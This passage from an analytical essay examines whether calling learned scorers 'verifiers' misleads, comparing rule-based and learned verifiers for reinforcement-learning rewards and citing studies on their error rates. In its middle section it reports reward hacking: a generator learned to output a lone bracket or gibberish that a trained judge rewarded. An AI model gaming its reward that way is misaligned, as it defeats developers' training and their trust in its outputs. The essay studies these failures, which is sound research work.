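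The objection to a learned verifier seems less serious if verification by proof can also fall short of certainty. But the criticism from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, and from Fetzer, is also evidence that computer scientists took "program verification" to promise certainty, because otherwise there would have been nothing to dispute. Proof kernels have since answered part of the 1979 complaint because they can check proofs that nobody wants to read, but someone still has to read the theorem, as the dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result showed.

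### Errors in programmatic checks

Nobody in this debate claims that a learned scorer is guaranteed to be right. The fixed programs that give the verdict in "verifiable rewards" make errors too. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang and colleagues, May 2025) studied these errors using 8,000 solutions to problems from four datasets. GPT-4o labeled each solution by comparing it with the reference answer. GPT-4o can also make mistakes, but its agreement with human annotators was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

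The rule-based programs missed 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on a harder math dataset, and more than 40% on general science questions. They also rejected more of the correct answers that stronger generators produced. Some errors start with the answer key, since a program can change the mathematical expression when it converts the reference answer into its own format, as *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes.

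*Checking the Checkers* includes a simple model of how such errors affect training. Let ρ⁻ be the share of correct responses that the verifier refuses and ρ⁺ the share of wrong ones that it rewards. If the reward is 1 or 0, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺

A common training method compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same problem. The share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded, called J, therefore determines the strength of the signal. A program that rejects 14% of correct answers and rewards no wrong ones has a J of 0.86. The generator then learns from a weaker signal than an error-free program would give, but the signal still favours correct answers.

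A learned verifier could have a higher J and still be worse. If it makes each kind of error 5% of the time, J is 0.90, but the formula assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. If the wrongly rewarded responses share a feature that the generator can learn to produce, ρ⁺ will rise during training. *Checking the Checkers* calls such errors "exploitable".

Huang and colleagues trained a generator using a rule-based program to judge its answers. In other runs, a small language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. The generator's best average score on six math benchmarks was 55.0% with the program alone and 57.3% when an ordinary language model was the second judge. A judge trained specifically for verification was more accurate on the labelled solutions, but the generator's best score with it was only 55.6%. After about 450 rounds of training, this judge's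 rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same generator got worse. The generator had learned to write a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, instead of an answer.

In a separate test, the trained judge accepted near-empty answers of this kind 29.5% of the time. On a problem that the generator solves one time in ten, it would be rewarded about three times as often for typing a bracket as for trying to solve the problem. An engineer who thinks of both scorers as "verifiers" and picks the more accurate one could easily choose the trained judge, misled as much by the accuracy figures as by the name.

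One learned verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was less fragile. It accepted at most about 1% of the adversarial answers in each of six main categories, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. These results are good evidence for using it, but the test covered only 13 kinds of attack, and a stronger generator might find others.

Some tasks have a sound check, and Kambhampati's group insists on using one wherever possible. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) examines three kinds of reasoning and planning problem, including the Game of 24, where a short program can check whether a proposed expression equals 24. The language model often did worse when it had to judge and correct its own solutions than when it made a single guess. It did well when it made many guesses and a sound verifier picked out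 a correct one. The GSM8K design is the same, except that its scorer is learned.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group added external verifiers to OpenAI's o1 model, which had usually produced incoherent plans for problems with no solution. Any plan the verifier accepted was guaranteed to be valid, though the combined system might find none. Even this group relaxes its standard for practical problems where nobody can write a complete checker. It expects several partial critics to review a plan and counts their agreement as verification.

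### Evidence of confusion

It is harder to show that the word makes readers expect a guarantee. Mitchell argues that such names can mislead the public and the media, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if researchers consider them harmless shorthand. That is plausible, but she gives no experiment that separates the effect of a name from the effect of impressive results.

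Kambhampati suggests the confusion could arise in tasks where people can't write a sound verifier, because it is then easier to mistake a language model for a reasonable critic. No program can check a model's assessment of an essay or a business plan, as one can in the Game of 24, so the model's mistakes are less likely to be noticed.

Some published descriptions show this confusion. The survey by Venktesh and colleagues describes an outcome reward model (ORM) as judging the final answer "without inspecting intermediate steps". That is true of an answer check, but the GSM8K verifier, which the survey cites as an example, reads the whole solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes a similar mistake when it reduces an ORM's score to exact matching. The word "outcome" probably causes as much of this confusion as "verifier" does, since it suggests that the model looks only at the final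 answer.

The survey's other example concerns formal verification. Venktesh and colleagues write that "symbolic verifiers offer formal guarantees", but their symbolic category includes the PRMs that Kamoi and colleagues trained on labels from formal tools. Those PRMs are neural networks and offer no such guarantees. The sentence is a loose generalisation about a varied category, and Venktesh and colleagues may know that these PRMs make mistakes. But a reader who trusted their classification would wrongly believe that the PRMs offer formal guarantees.

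OpenAI's announcement of the GSM8K work could mislead in the same way, because it describes trying until a solution works. The paper's wording is more careful, which is a fair defence of Cobbe and colleagues, but it helps only people who read the paper. It is unknown whether the announcement misled anyone.

There is no well-known case of someone accepting a false result because they mistook a learned verifier for a proof checker, and no published study seems to have tested what readers take the word to mean. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving two groups the same description of the GSM8K system, with "verifier" in one version and "scorer" in the other, and asking how many of 100 top-ranked solutions are likely to be wrong. They would need to recruit logicians, machine learning researchers and members of the public separately, because the word could mislead other readers even if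 it doesn't mislead specialists who use it every day.
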